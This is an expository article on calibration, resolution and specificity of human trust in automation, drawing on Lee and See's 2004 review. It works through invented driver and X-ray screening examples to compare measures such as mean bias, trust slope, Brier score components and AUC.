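# Calibration, Resolution and Specificity of Trust in Automation

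## Appropriate trust and the terms that describe it

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include autopilots and the function in many cars that steers back when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. A system like these that advises a person or acts for them is called an aid. Aids sometimes fail, so a person who works with one has to judge how much to rely on it. Human factors researchers call the person's trust appropriate when it matches what the aid can do.

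"Matches" is an imprecise word, because a driver can judge correctly how well a lane-keeping function performs over a year of driving but misjudge it on every wet evening. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing such cases comes from *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa. Lee and See described the match by four properties of a person's trust: calibration, resolution, functional specificity and temporal specificity. They credited calibration to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994), and resolution to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), but cited no source for the two kinds of specificity.

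They wanted these properties to help explain two kinds of failure that Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on an aid, and it can end in poor monitoring or biased decisions. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is the rejection of an aid that could have helped, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers. Calibration, resolution and specificity describe an attitude, and many other factors can affect whether that attitude leads to behavior such as misuse or disuse.

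### An attitude and a behaviour

Before 2004, researchers disagreed about what kind of thing trust is. Lee and See grouped the definitions into several families. Rotter (1967) treated trust as an expectancy that one can rely on another's word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definition was then the most widely used, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Others, including Deutsch (1960), used the word for the state of risk that people enter by acting.

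Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, a driver forms beliefs about her new car's lane-keeping by reading the manual and noticing that the car held its lane on her last few trips. These beliefs give her a more or less favourable feeling about the lane-keeping, which is her attitude. She sets off intending to switch it on, and on the motorway she does. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behaviour. Lee and See therefore define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The definition includes goals because the question of trust only arises when a person depends on the aid for something they want.

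Trust should be defined as an attitude because other factors also affect intentions and behaviour, and anyone who defines trust as either of these will count the effects of those factors as trust. In Lee and See's model, workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the aid affect whether a person forms the intention to rely on it. So does curiosity, since people sometimes knowingly give up some performance to find out how a system behaves. Lack of time and mistakes in setting up the aid then affect whether the person carries out that intention. Our driver may trust her lane-keeping completely and still steer by hand because her exit is 300 metres ahead.

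Lee and See single out self-confidence as particularly important. Operators in Lee and Moray's 1994 experiments tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and little trust in the automatic controller, and to choose the automatic controller when they had little confidence in themselves. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) found that errors in a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Participants in Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) had more confidence in themselves than in an aid that was modelled on their own behaviour and therefore performed exactly as well as they did.

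People who monitor a highly reliable aid while doing other tasks miss many of its failures, whereas people with no other tasks catch almost all of them. Lee and See count these misses as a sign of overtrust, but they also report Moray's (2003) explanation that when checking takes effort and failures are rare, the best policy is to check seldom and accept missing some failures. A missed failure on its own is therefore weak evidence of overtrust.

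An experimenter who records only when people switch an aid on cannot tell low trust from high self-confidence, or high trust from exhaustion. Lee and See describe reliance as a choice between engaging and disengaging an aid, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification, since an aid may have many modes and a person may rely on it to varying degrees.

### Where the terms came from

Muir started from accounts of trust between people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) had described how trust grows in close relationships, from a sense that the other person is predictable, to a sense that they are dependable, to something like faith. Muir argued that trust in a machine passes through similar stages. Lee and See cite her for the idea of calibration, which is the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. Increasing trust improves calibration only when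 the person trusts the machine too little.

Her stages fared less well than her idea of calibration. When Muir and Moray tested them in 1996, faith mattered early, and dependability and predictability came after it. Lee and See explain this reversal by the fact that the operators had read what the automation was for but had not yet seen how well it worked. They therefore replaced the stages with three kinds of information that can support trust at any time. Performance is what the aid does and how reliably it has done it, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Our driver has information about performance if she has watched the car hold its lane, about process if she knows that the car uses a camera to detect painted lines, and about purpose if she has read in the manual that the designers meant the function for motorways.

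This account also suggests that poorly calibrated trust can be corrected by finding out what kind of information the person lacks and supplying it. A driver who knows only the system's purpose may expect too much of it, while one who has seen it fail twice and knows nothing about its camera may expect too little on a clear day.

Calibration compares trust with capability but leaves open what a person should do when capability varies. Lee and See take the notion of resolution, "how precisely a judgment of trust differentiates levels of automation capability", from a paper by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (dated 1998 in the manuscript of Lee and See's review and 1999 in the printed article). They also name the three among several researchers who had acknowledged that context matters for appropriate trust. Lee and See report two more ideas from a 2000 paper by Cohen alone: that one can treat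 trust as a conclusion for which a person argues from evidence, and that people who can tell contexts apart precisely may trust more appropriately.

In 2004, Lee and See put the two strands side by side and also asked whether a person's trust applies to the whole system or one function of it, and to the long run or the present moment.

### One driver, four properties

Some invented figures make the definitions easier to hold on to. Suppose that the lane-keeping holds the lane on 90 of every 100 stretches of dry road, and on only 50 of every 100 in heavy rain, because glare on the wet surface hides the painted lines from the camera. The same car has a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front on 95 stretches in 100, whatever the weather. These success rates are the capability of the two functions. Let the driver state her trust on the same scale, as the number of stretches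 out of 100 on which she counts on a function to work. (Strictly, such a number is a belief about performance, and trust on Lee and See's definition is an attitude that rests on beliefs. Many researchers put up with the difference, since without a common scale nobody can say that trust is higher or lower than capability.)

**Calibration** is the correspondence between trust and capability. On a dry road, a trust of 90 in the lane-keeping is well calibrated, 99 is overtrust, and 60 is undertrust. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a slightly misleading term because in ordinary speech it suggests suspicion. A driver who gives the lane-keeping 50 in heavy rain is suspicious of it but perfectly calibrated. Mean bias is average trust minus average capability over many stretches of road.

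**Resolution** is how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability. Suppose our driver rates her trust in the lane-keeping at 72 on dry roads and 68 in the rain, while its capability falls from 90 to 50. The trust slope is the change in trust per unit change in capability, which here is 4/40, or 0.1. The slope is 1 when trust matches capability perfectly and 0 when trust never changes. If she drives equally often in both kinds of weather, her mean bias is zero, because her average trust and the system's average capability are both 70.

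People who evaluate weather forecasts also use "resolution" for a component of the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. This component measures how much outcome rates differ between the groups of cases that a judge tells apart. It is related to Lee and See's resolution but different from it, so it is called forecast resolution here.

**Functional specificity** is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions, sub-functions or modes. A driver with high functional specificity has one level of trust in the lane-keeping, another in the cruise control, and perhaps a third in the lane-keeping on tight bends. A driver with low functional specificity has a single level of trust in the driver assistance as a whole. If the lane-keeping wanders in the rain, she may stop using the cruise control as well, although nothing is wrong with it. When a fault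 in one of several separate aids lowers people's trust in all of them, the pattern is called system-wide trust. In two experiments that Lee and See cite, however, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar, independent controllers.

**Temporal specificity** is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those the situation causes. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust in the lane-keeping would fall when the rain starts and rise again when it stops. With low temporal specificity, her trust would respond only to long-term changes, such as a slow decline in capability as the camera ages.

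A person can have a high level of trust in automation and still be sensitive to differences in its capability. In several studies that Lee and See cite, some people's trust changed a lot as the automation's capability changed, while other people's trust hardly changed. They also report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire meant to detect complacency about automation. Surprisingly, when the aid's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can currently do. One such study can't establish that, but it is a reason not to interpret a high level of trust as a failure to discriminate.

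### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See show calibration and resolution in a single diagram. The horizontal axis is the automation's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, and the vertical axis is trust. Trust equals capability along a diagonal line that rises from the corner where both are low. The area above the line is overtrust and the area below it is distrust. To show resolution, they mark a range on each axis and connect the two. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, and good when a range of capability maps onto "the same range of trust".

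On a dry road, the lane-keeping has a capability of 90 and the driver's trust is 72, which puts her below the diagonal. In rain, capability is 50 and her trust is 68, which puts her above it. She therefore undertrusts the lane-keeping when it works well and overtrusts it when it works badly. A line through her two points crosses the diagonal only once, at 70. Anyone whose trust rises more slowly than capability can match it at one level at most, and the mismatch grows as capability moves away from that level.

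Another driver might rate her trust in the lane-keeping system at 100 on dry roads and 60 in the rain. Both ratings are ten points above the diagonal, so she overtrusts the system in both cases, but her trust falls in the rain by as much as the system's performance does. Her problem is much easier to fix, because lowering her trust by ten points would correct it in both conditions.

The diagram does not show specificity, because its axes don't indicate which function or moment a point describes. An investigator who plotted one point for the whole car, averaged over a year, could place it on the diagonal and never learn that the driver trusts the car just as much in the rain. Low specificity can still show up if the investigator plots functions and situations separately. If a driver trusts all the assistance equally, lane-keeping in the rain and cruise control appear at the same height, though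 they differ by 45 points in capability. This compressed range of trust is poor resolution. Poor specificity is therefore one cause of poor resolution, but there are others. For example, a driver may know exactly which function is weak, and when, but underestimate how weak it is.

The diagram labels overtrust as "leading to misuse" and distrust as "leading to disuse", which is slightly too strong. The caption's "may lead" is right because many things can intervene between an attitude and an action.

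### Two ambiguous terms

Lee and See define resolution by precision but draw it as the width of a range, and a driver's trust can have one without the other. If the driver who answers 72 on dry roads and 68 in the rain does so every time, her range is tiny, but one could tell the weather from her answers without a mistake. Another driver averages 90 on dry roads and 50 in the rain, but her answers are so erratic that a low one on a dry day often falls below a high one on a wet day. Her range is as wide as it should be, yet any particular answer is a poor guide to how well the lane-keeping is working. The first driver arguably has better resolution by the definition in the text, while the second has better resolution by the diagram. The trust slope measures width. Forecast resolution is closer to precision, because it depends on how a judge sorts the cases and not on the numbers the judge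 attaches to them.

The phrase "the same range of trust" could mean a range of the same width or one with the same end points. The same width fits the definition better, because the driver whose trust is ten points too high in all weather then has good resolution. Requiring the same end points would exclude her and make resolution include part of calibration. Under either reading, trust must also rise with capability. Otherwise, a confused driver whose trust in the lane-keeping was 50 on dry roads and 90 in the rain would qualify.

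Temporal specificity also covers two abilities, and Lee and See state both. They write that the term implies a change over time as trust adjusts to failures, and that it also addresses the adjustments people should make when the situation changes what the automation can do. For example, a driver with only the first ability might lose trust within a minute when the car drifts twice in the rain, then regain it after a few miles of good lane-keeping. A driver with only the second might lower her trust as soon as she turns on the wipers, before anything has gone wrong, because she knows that rain can impair the camera. If a software update then makes the lane-keeping worse in all weather, the first driver notices the same day, while the second continues for months with one level of trust for dry roads and another for wet roads, both out of date.

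The first driver adjusts quickly and the second is sensitive to context, and the definition doesn't rank them. On the road, the first driver has to experience a failure before she can learn from it, and that failure may be an accident. A lesson about cameras and wet tarmac would help her, while a display of recent performance would help the second driver. Later in their review, Lee and See tie temporal specificity to the time constant of trust, a measure of how fast trust changes, which doesn't cover sensitivity to context.

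### How reliance limits what people can learn

A driver can match her trust to the lane-keeping system only if she sees what it does, which depends partly on whether she already trusts it. In Lee and See's model, trust and reliance form a feedback loop. People who distrust an aid tend not to use it, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. People who trust an aid highly check it less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to rely on the aid for everything and another to do everything by hand.

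How much people can learn about an aid without relying on it depends on what the aid does. If it gathers information, for example by highlighting possible targets on a screen, people can watch it work while ignoring its suggestions. If it carries out actions, as a pump controller or a lane-keeping function does, they have to engage it to see how it performs. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust does not fully recover after a faulty controller improves, because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see it working.

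The loop affects all four properties. A driver who uses the lane-keeping only on dry roads sees only one end of its range of performance, so her trust in it for rain is guesswork. If she switches everything off after one bad experience, she learns nothing further about either function. Lee and See add that poor temporal specificity acts as a delay in the loop, which makes reliance unstable. Her trust would then still be falling after the rain had stopped, and she would be steering by hand on the dry roads where the car steers well.

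### When capability depends on the situation

Lee and See recommend that designers evaluate trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. They add that specificity and resolution are particularly critical when the automation's performance depends heavily on context. They list this point without arguing for it there, but the reason is easy to infer.

If a lane-keeping function works on 90 of every 100 stretches in all weather and on all roads, the driver needs only one level of trust. If it works on 90 of every 100 dry stretches but only 50 of every 100 wet ones, and the two are equally common, a driver who settles on 70 for both is right on average. Her trust is still 20 points too low on dry roads and 20 points too high on wet ones, where the error is dangerous. Changing her overall level of trust would reduce one error only by increasing the other, so she has to distinguish between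 the two conditions. The more the function's capability varies, the larger the errors that a correct average can conceal.

Lee and See could offer little experimental support in 2004. They cite Masalonis (2000), who found that training made trust more appropriate when the reliability of decision aids for air traffic controllers varied with the situation. They also cite Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), who studied pilots using a partly reliable display that predicted the paths of aircraft. Knowing that the display was imperfect helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. As Lee and See describe it, this result concerns the display's overall reliability more than differences between situations, so it provides evidence about calibration but little about resolution. They acknowledge that little research had addressed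 how to keep trust appropriate when a changing context alters what the automation can do.

Lee and See advise trainers to teach how particular situations affect the automation. They advise designers to reveal the context, help people classify the situation they are in, and show how past performance has depended on the situation. For the lane-keeping system, that would mean giving one success rate for dry roads and another for rain, instead of a single figure for the model. A simple display may be enough. Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) coded the reliability of several sources of information by brightness, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Lee and See make an exception for some time-critical decisions, where they would give the final authority to the automation.

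Their more general advice begins with a warning to design for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Trust is easy to raise with features that have no obvious link to how well the system works. In the studies that Lee and See collect, formal photographs, cool colours and balanced layouts raised people's trust in web pages and articles, and more realistic images made people rely more on an aid that pointed out targets. On the diagram, such features move every point upwards. This would help a driver who undertrusts in all weathers, but it would make the worst errors bigger for one who ignores the rain.

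Lee and See prefer that designers show an aid's past performance, its purpose and its intermediate results, and simplify its algorithms so that people can follow them. The most capable algorithm may be very hard to understand, so they suggest that in some circumstances a simpler, less capable aid is better because people can tell when to rely on it. For example, suppose a lane-keeping function that works on half of wet stretches were changed to switch itself off whenever the wipers came on. It would no longer help on those stretches, but the driver would not have to work out how rain affects the camera. Lee and See left the question of how often this trade is worthwhile to later research.

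## How accurate average trust can hide poor discrimination

Suppose two drivers both have a mean bias of zero in their trust in lane-keeping. One driver's trust barely changes with the weather, while the other's falls in the rain exactly as far as the system's performance does. Mean bias doesn't distinguish them, yet it is the easiest measure to compute because it needs only one figure for trust and one for capability. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, a review of research on automation at work, defines calibrated trust as the difference between a person's belief in a system's trustworthiness and its actual trustworthiness. An investigator who takes that difference once, for the system as a whole, measures only mean bias.

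Other measures do separate the two drivers, but they differ in what they count as telling good performance from bad. A small invented example can show the differences. It treats trust as the user's stated probability that the aid is right about the current case, though an ordinary trust rating may not mean this.

In *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) reinterpreted three models as models of trust: signal detection, the calibration of people's estimates of statistical parameters, and the internal models that engineers use in control systems. The estimation model is the closest to the approach taken here. If trust is something like an estimate of how often the aid succeeds, one can check it against the true success rate. Sheridan illustrated the models with simple examples and offered them as a source of measures for later experiments.

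In a companion paper, *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019), Sheridan lists seven objective attributes that bear on trust, including statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness and understandability. A success rate therefore measures only part of what makes an aid worth trusting. Sheridan thinks reliability is nearly the only attribute that matters for the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For a coffee machine, it may matter less than whether the owner can understand the instructions.

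### Four users of one aid

Suppose that an aid examines X-ray images of bags and reports whether each bag contains a weapon. Half of the bags are clear and half are cluttered with cables and chargers. The aid gives the right answer on 95% of clear bags and 65% of cluttered ones, which makes 80% overall. Four people use it:

- The constant user trusts the aid at 80% on every bag.
- The matched user trusts it at 95% on clear bags and 65% on cluttered ones.
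- The compressed user trusts it at 85% on clear bags and 75% on cluttered ones.
- The inverted user trusts it at 65% on clear bags and 95% on cluttered ones, perhaps because she thinks that clutter is where a computer beats the human eye.

**Mean bias** is the average of *p* − *c* over all the bags, where *p* is a user's trust in the aid on a given bag and *c* is the aid's capability on bags of that type, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant user's trust is 0.15 too low on clear bags and 0.15 too high on cluttered ones. The compressed user's errors are −0.10 and +0.10, and the inverted user's are −0.30 and +0.30. In each case the two errors cancel. The matched user has no errors, so mean bias is zero for all four users.

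**Mean absolute error** is the average of the same differences without their signs, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. It is 0.15 for the constant user, 0 for the matched user, 0.10 for the compressed user and 0.30 for the inverted user. This ranking is sensible, but the measure shows only the size of the errors, not their pattern. Someone who trusts the aid at 85% on clear bags and 55% on cluttered ones has the same mean absolute error as the compressed user, although her trust falls by the full 30 points when the aid gets worse.

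The pattern shows up in the **trust slope**:

slope = (*p* on clear bags − *p* on cluttered bags) / (*c* on clear bags − *c* on cluttered bags)

The denominator is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 for every user. The constant user's trust doesn't change, so her slope is 0. The matched user's slope is 0.30/0.30 = 1, the compressed user's is 0.10/0.30 = 1/3, and the inverted user's is −0.30/0.30 = −1. With more than two levels of capability, an investigator can fit a straight line through the pairs of trust and capability and use its slope. Raising or lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change the slope, so the investigator has to read it together with the bias.

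### The Brier score and its three parts

An investigator often doesn't know *c*. She sees only that the aid was right about one bag and wrong about another. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 as a way to evaluate forecasters, works directly from such outcomes:

B = (1/N) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

N is the number of bags, *pᵢ* is the user's trust on bag *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the aid was right about that bag and 0 if it was wrong. Σ means adding up the squared differences for all the bags. Lower scores are better, and a user would score zero only by trusting the aid completely whenever it is right and not at all whenever it is wrong.

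For the constant user, the squared difference is (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 on the 80% of bags where the aid is right, and (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 on the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. By the same calculation, the matched user scores 0.0475 on clear bags and 0.2275 on cluttered ones, or 0.1375 overall. The compressed user scores 0.0575 and 0.2375, or 0.1475 overall. The inverted user scores 0.1375 and 0.3175, or 0.2275 overall. Even the matched user scores well above zero, because she knows how often the aid fails on cluttered bags but not which ones it will get wrong.

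A single score mixes several virtues. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the three terms, the investigator sorts the bags into groups by the rating that the user gave. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets them out as follows, with slightly different symbols:

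- reliability = Σ (*nₖ*/N) × (*oₖ* − *Pₖ*)²
- resolution = Σ (*nₖ*/N) × (*oₖ* − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Here *Pₖ* is the *k*th distinct rating the user gives, *nₖ* is the number of bags that receive it, and *oₖ* is the share of those bags on which the aid is right. The aid's overall success rate is *ō*, and the sums run over *k*.

The "reliability" term measures how far the user's ratings are from the aid's success rates at those ratings, so a low value is good. The name is awkward here because the term does not measure how reliable the aid is. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label. The resolution term is the forecast resolution from the previous section, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the aid's overall success rate, so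 it is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for all four users.

The matched user forms two groups of equal size, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.65. Her ratings equal those rates, so her reliability term is 0. Each rate is 0.15 from the overall rate of 0.80, so her resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. Her score is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1375, as before. The compressed and inverted users form the same two groups, so they have the same resolution. The compressed user's ratings miss the success rates by 0.10, which gives a reliability term of 0.01 and a score of 0.1475. The inverted user's ratings miss by 0.30, which gives a reliability term of 0.09 and a score of 0.2275.

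The constant user gives every bag the same rating, so all the bags fall into one group. That group's success rate is the overall rate, so her resolution is 0. Her rating also equals that rate, so her reliability term is 0 too. A weather forecaster would call her perfectly calibrated, yet her trust is off by 15 points on every bag. Both descriptions are correct because the two measures group the bags differently. Murphy's reliability term compares trust with outcomes among bags to which she gave the same rating, while mean absolute error compares them within groups the investigator forms by looking at the bags.

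### The area under the ROC curve

The last measure comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how well people and instruments tell a signal from noise. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lists among the theory's advantages that it measures accuracy independently of bias and can be applied to a person, a machine or both together. Here the "signal" is that the aid is right, and the response is the user's trust.

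The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of the aid's right answers that receive trust above a cut-off against the share of its wrong answers that do, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the user trusted the aid more on a randomly chosen bag where it was right than on a randomly chosen bag where it was wrong, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

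Suppose the aid screens 100 clear bags and 100 cluttered ones. It is right on 95 of the clear bags and 65 of the cluttered ones, and wrong on the other 5 and 35. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 160 × 40 = 6,400 pairs. The matched user ranks a pair correctly when the right answer came from a clear bag and the wrong one from a cluttered bag, which happens in 95 × 35 = 3,325 pairs. She ranks 65 × 5 = 325 pairs backwards. The other 2,750 pairs are ties because both bags are of the same type. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so her AUC is (3,325 + 1,375)/6,400, or 0.73.

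The compressed user puts the bags in the same order, so her AUC is also 0.73. The inverted user orders the 325 pairs correctly and the 3,325 incorrectly, which gives an AUC of 0.27. The constant user ties on every pair and has an AUC of 0.50.

| User | Trust on clear / cluttered bags | Mean bias | Mean absolute error | Trust slope | Reliability term | Forecast resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
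| Constant | 80% / 80% | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Matched | 95% / 65% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.73 |
| Compressed | 85% / 75% | 0 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.1475 | 0.73 |
| Inverted | 65% / 95% | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.27 |

### What discrimination is worth to the user

Suppose each user, working alone, correctly judges 70% of clear bags and 70% of cluttered bags. She follows the aid only when her trust in it exceeds 70%, and otherwise uses her own judgement.

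The constant user always follows the aid, so she is right 80% of the time. The matched user follows the aid on clear bags, where it is right 95% of the time, and relies on herself on cluttered ones, where she is right 70% of the time. Her joint accuracy, meaning the accuracy of her final answers, is 82.5%. The inverted user relies on herself on clear bags, where she is right 70% of the time, and follows the aid on cluttered ones, where it is right 65% of the time. Her joint accuracy is 67.5%, which is lower than the 70% she would reach without the aid.

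The compressed user trusts the aid at 85% and 75%. Both figures exceed 70%, so she follows it every time. She is therefore right on 80% of bags, the same as the constant user, even though she knows which bags are harder for the aid.

The user's decision depends only on whether her trust in the aid is above or below her own accuracy, which is 70%. Compression pulls both of her trust ratings towards the average of 80%, so on cluttered bags her trust is 75% although the aid's capability is 65%. She therefore follows the aid on those bags when she would do better alone. If her own accuracy were 80%, compression would not affect her results. She would follow the aid on clear bags and ignore it on cluttered ones, and reach 87.5%, whether her trust was 95/65 or 85/75. The matched user chooses correctly between the aid and herself whatever her own accuracy. She treats the two kinds of bag differently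 if that accuracy is between 65% and 95%, while the compressed user does so only between 75% and 85%. The second range is a third as wide as the first because the compressed user's trust changes by only a third as much as the aid's capability, a trust slope of 1/3.

This also explains why the compressed user has a better Brier score than the constant user, although the two did equally well at the 70% threshold. If the user's own accuracy, and so her threshold, ranges evenly from 0 to 100%, the compressed user loses an average of 0.5 percentage points of joint accuracy relative to the matched user, the constant user 1.125 and the inverted user 4.5. Each loss is exactly half the gap between that user's Brier score and the matched user's. The Brier score is thus a kind of average over all the thresholds a user might have, and may be a poor guide to how well she does at her actual threshold.

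A fifth user is too cautious. She trusts the aid at 80% on clear bags and 50% on cluttered ones, so her mean bias is −0.15 and her slope is 1. Her Brier score is 0.16, the same as the constant user's. Merkle and Hartman note that when two forecasters have equal Brier scores, neither can be better than the other on both calibration and discrimination. Here, the constant user has the better reliability term and the cautious user has the better resolution. But the cautious user is right on 82.5% of bags, because her ratings are correctly above 70% for clear bags and below it for cluttered ones. An investigator who went by mean bias would conclude that she needs retraining and the constant user does not.

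Bias can still be harmful. If the cautious user were right 85% of the time on her own, she would never follow the aid, and would miss the five percentage points she could gain by following it on clear bags.

Counting how often people follow the aid cannot replace these measures. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by how often users accept a system's predictions. In the example, the constant and compressed users accept the aid's answer on every bag. The matched and inverted users, who are the best and worst performers of the four, each accept it on half of the bags. Acceptances therefore have to be counted separately for each type of case to measure discrimination. The same caution applies to Sheridan's definition of trust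 as a propensity to use the automation, measured by what people do or say they intend to do. If trust is measured only by what people do, the constant and compressed users have identical trust.

The rule of following the aid only above 70% is stricter than real behaviour. Earlier studies had found that people with aids often do worse than a statistically ideal combination of their own information and the aid's, and in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied people working with aids that were right 93% of the time. Suppose our users followed the aid on a share of bags equal to their trust in it and relied on themselves for the rest. The constant user would then be right on 78% of bags, the compressed user on 78.75% and the matched user on 80.25%. The compressed user would keep a third of the benefit of discriminating, in line with her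 slope, but everyone except the inverted user would do worse than under the strict rule. Compression therefore reduces the benefit even without a sharp threshold, but it removes the whole benefit only when there is one.

### Telling cases apart and trusting them differently

The compressed user has the same forecast resolution and AUC as the matched user, so by either measure she discriminates as well as possible for someone who sees only whether a bag is cluttered. But her resolution is poor by Lee and See's definition, because a 30-point difference in capability produces only a 10-point difference in her trust.

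Her ratings don't appear in the formula for forecast resolution, so she could change them to 81% and 79% without affecting it. AUC wouldn't change either, because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which would stay the same.

Siegert explains the reliability and resolution terms through recalibration, which replaces each of the user's ratings with the success rate observed for that rating. The reliability term is the resulting improvement in the Brier score. The resolution term is the difference between the recalibrated score and the score of someone who always states the overall success rate. Recalibration gives the compressed and inverted users the same ratings as the matched user. It leaves the constant user's ratings unchanged because they contain no distinctions to recover.

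Forecast resolution therefore measures how much information the ratings give someone who knows how to translate them into success rates. This suits a weather service, which can correct its forecasts before publishing them. The X-ray screener acts on her own uncorrected trust, so Lee and See's notion of resolution is usually better for predicting what she will do. Forecast resolution is more useful for deciding how to help her. A user with compressed ratings already recognises the bags on which the aid struggles and needs to learn only the two success rates, whereas a user with constant ratings may also have to learn that clutter matters.

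Forecast resolution also does not depend on direction, because it squares the differences. The inverted user, who trusts the aid most where it is worst, still gets the full 0.0225. Merkle and Hartman allow for this when they describe discrimination, since their good forecaster assigns "larger (or different)" probabilities to the things that happen. AUC and the trust slope do depend on direction.

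Another decomposition of the Brier score, which Yates published in 1982 and Merkle and Hartman also review, has a component closer to Lee and See's resolution. This component is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how much they rise and fall together. It is 0.0225 for the matched user, 0.0075 for the compressed user, 0 for the constant user and −0.0225 for the inverted user. (Merkle and Hartman give zero as its minimum, which excludes negative values like the inverted user's.) Dividing each covariance by 0.0225, the variance of the aid's capability across the bags, gives the trust slope.

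Yates's decomposition also includes the square of the mean bias, called "calibration-in-the-large". Merkle and Hartman warn that this term is often close to zero simply because it is squared. If an event happens 40% of the time and a forecaster gives it an average probability of 50%, Merkle and Hartman's version of the measure is only 0.02.

AUC still adds information because the slope depends on average ratings for each kind of bag. An erratic user can have a slope of 1 while giving many cluttered bags higher ratings than many clear ones, which would put her AUC below 0.73.

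### Averages over people

Averaging over people or over time can hide individual users' errors, just as averaging over cases did. Suppose that half of a group trusts the aid at 95% on every bag and the other half trusts it at 65% on every bag. The group's average trust is 80% and its mean bias is zero, the same as for a single user who trusts the aid at 80% on every bag. But the people at 95% always follow the aid and are right 80% of the time, while those at 65% never follow it and are right 70% of the time. Their average accuracy is 75%, five points below that of the constant user. Telling the whole group to trust the aid more would help the people at 65% but wouldn't change the choices of those at 95%.

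Reporting trust separately for clear and cluttered bags avoids some of this problem, but not all of it. If half of the people were matched users and half were inverted users, average trust would be 80% on both kinds of bag, which would hide the fact that everyone had noticed the clutter.

A more likely mixture is one-third matched users and two-thirds constant users. Their average trust is 85% on clear bags and 75% on cluttered ones, the same as the compressed user's ratings. The group's average slope is 1/3, but no individual has that slope, since matched users have a slope of 1 and constant users a slope of 0. The differences between people that Lee and See reported make such mixtures a real possibility. The two kinds of group need different training. Compressed users need to learn that the difference between clear and cluttered bags is bigger than they think. In the mixed group, a third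 of users need no help and the rest need to learn that there is a difference at all. The two groups have the same average ratings, but the spread of individual slopes can distinguish them.

### Correlations between people

Many studies give different people aids of different reliability and ask whether trust is higher where the aid is better. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants rated their trust after 40 trials with an automated aid. In regressions across about 75 people that controlled for how trusting each person was to begin with, the aid's reliability predicted trust on two scales, with coefficients of 0.77 and 1.00.

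This is good evidence that people's overall trust depends on an aid's overall performance. But each participant contributed only one level of reliability and one final rating per scale, so the regression had no data on how trust varied from case to case. It therefore can't show whether any participant could tell when the aid was performing well or badly, and its coefficient of 1.00 isn't a trust slope of 1 in any one person.

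In another invented example, three people use three different aids, which are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time overall. Each aid is ten points more accurate than its average on clear bags and ten points less accurate on cluttered ones. If each person reports her aid's overall accuracy as her trust in it for every bag, trust and reliability correlate perfectly across the three people. But none of them discriminates, because each trusts her aid equally on clear and cluttered bags.

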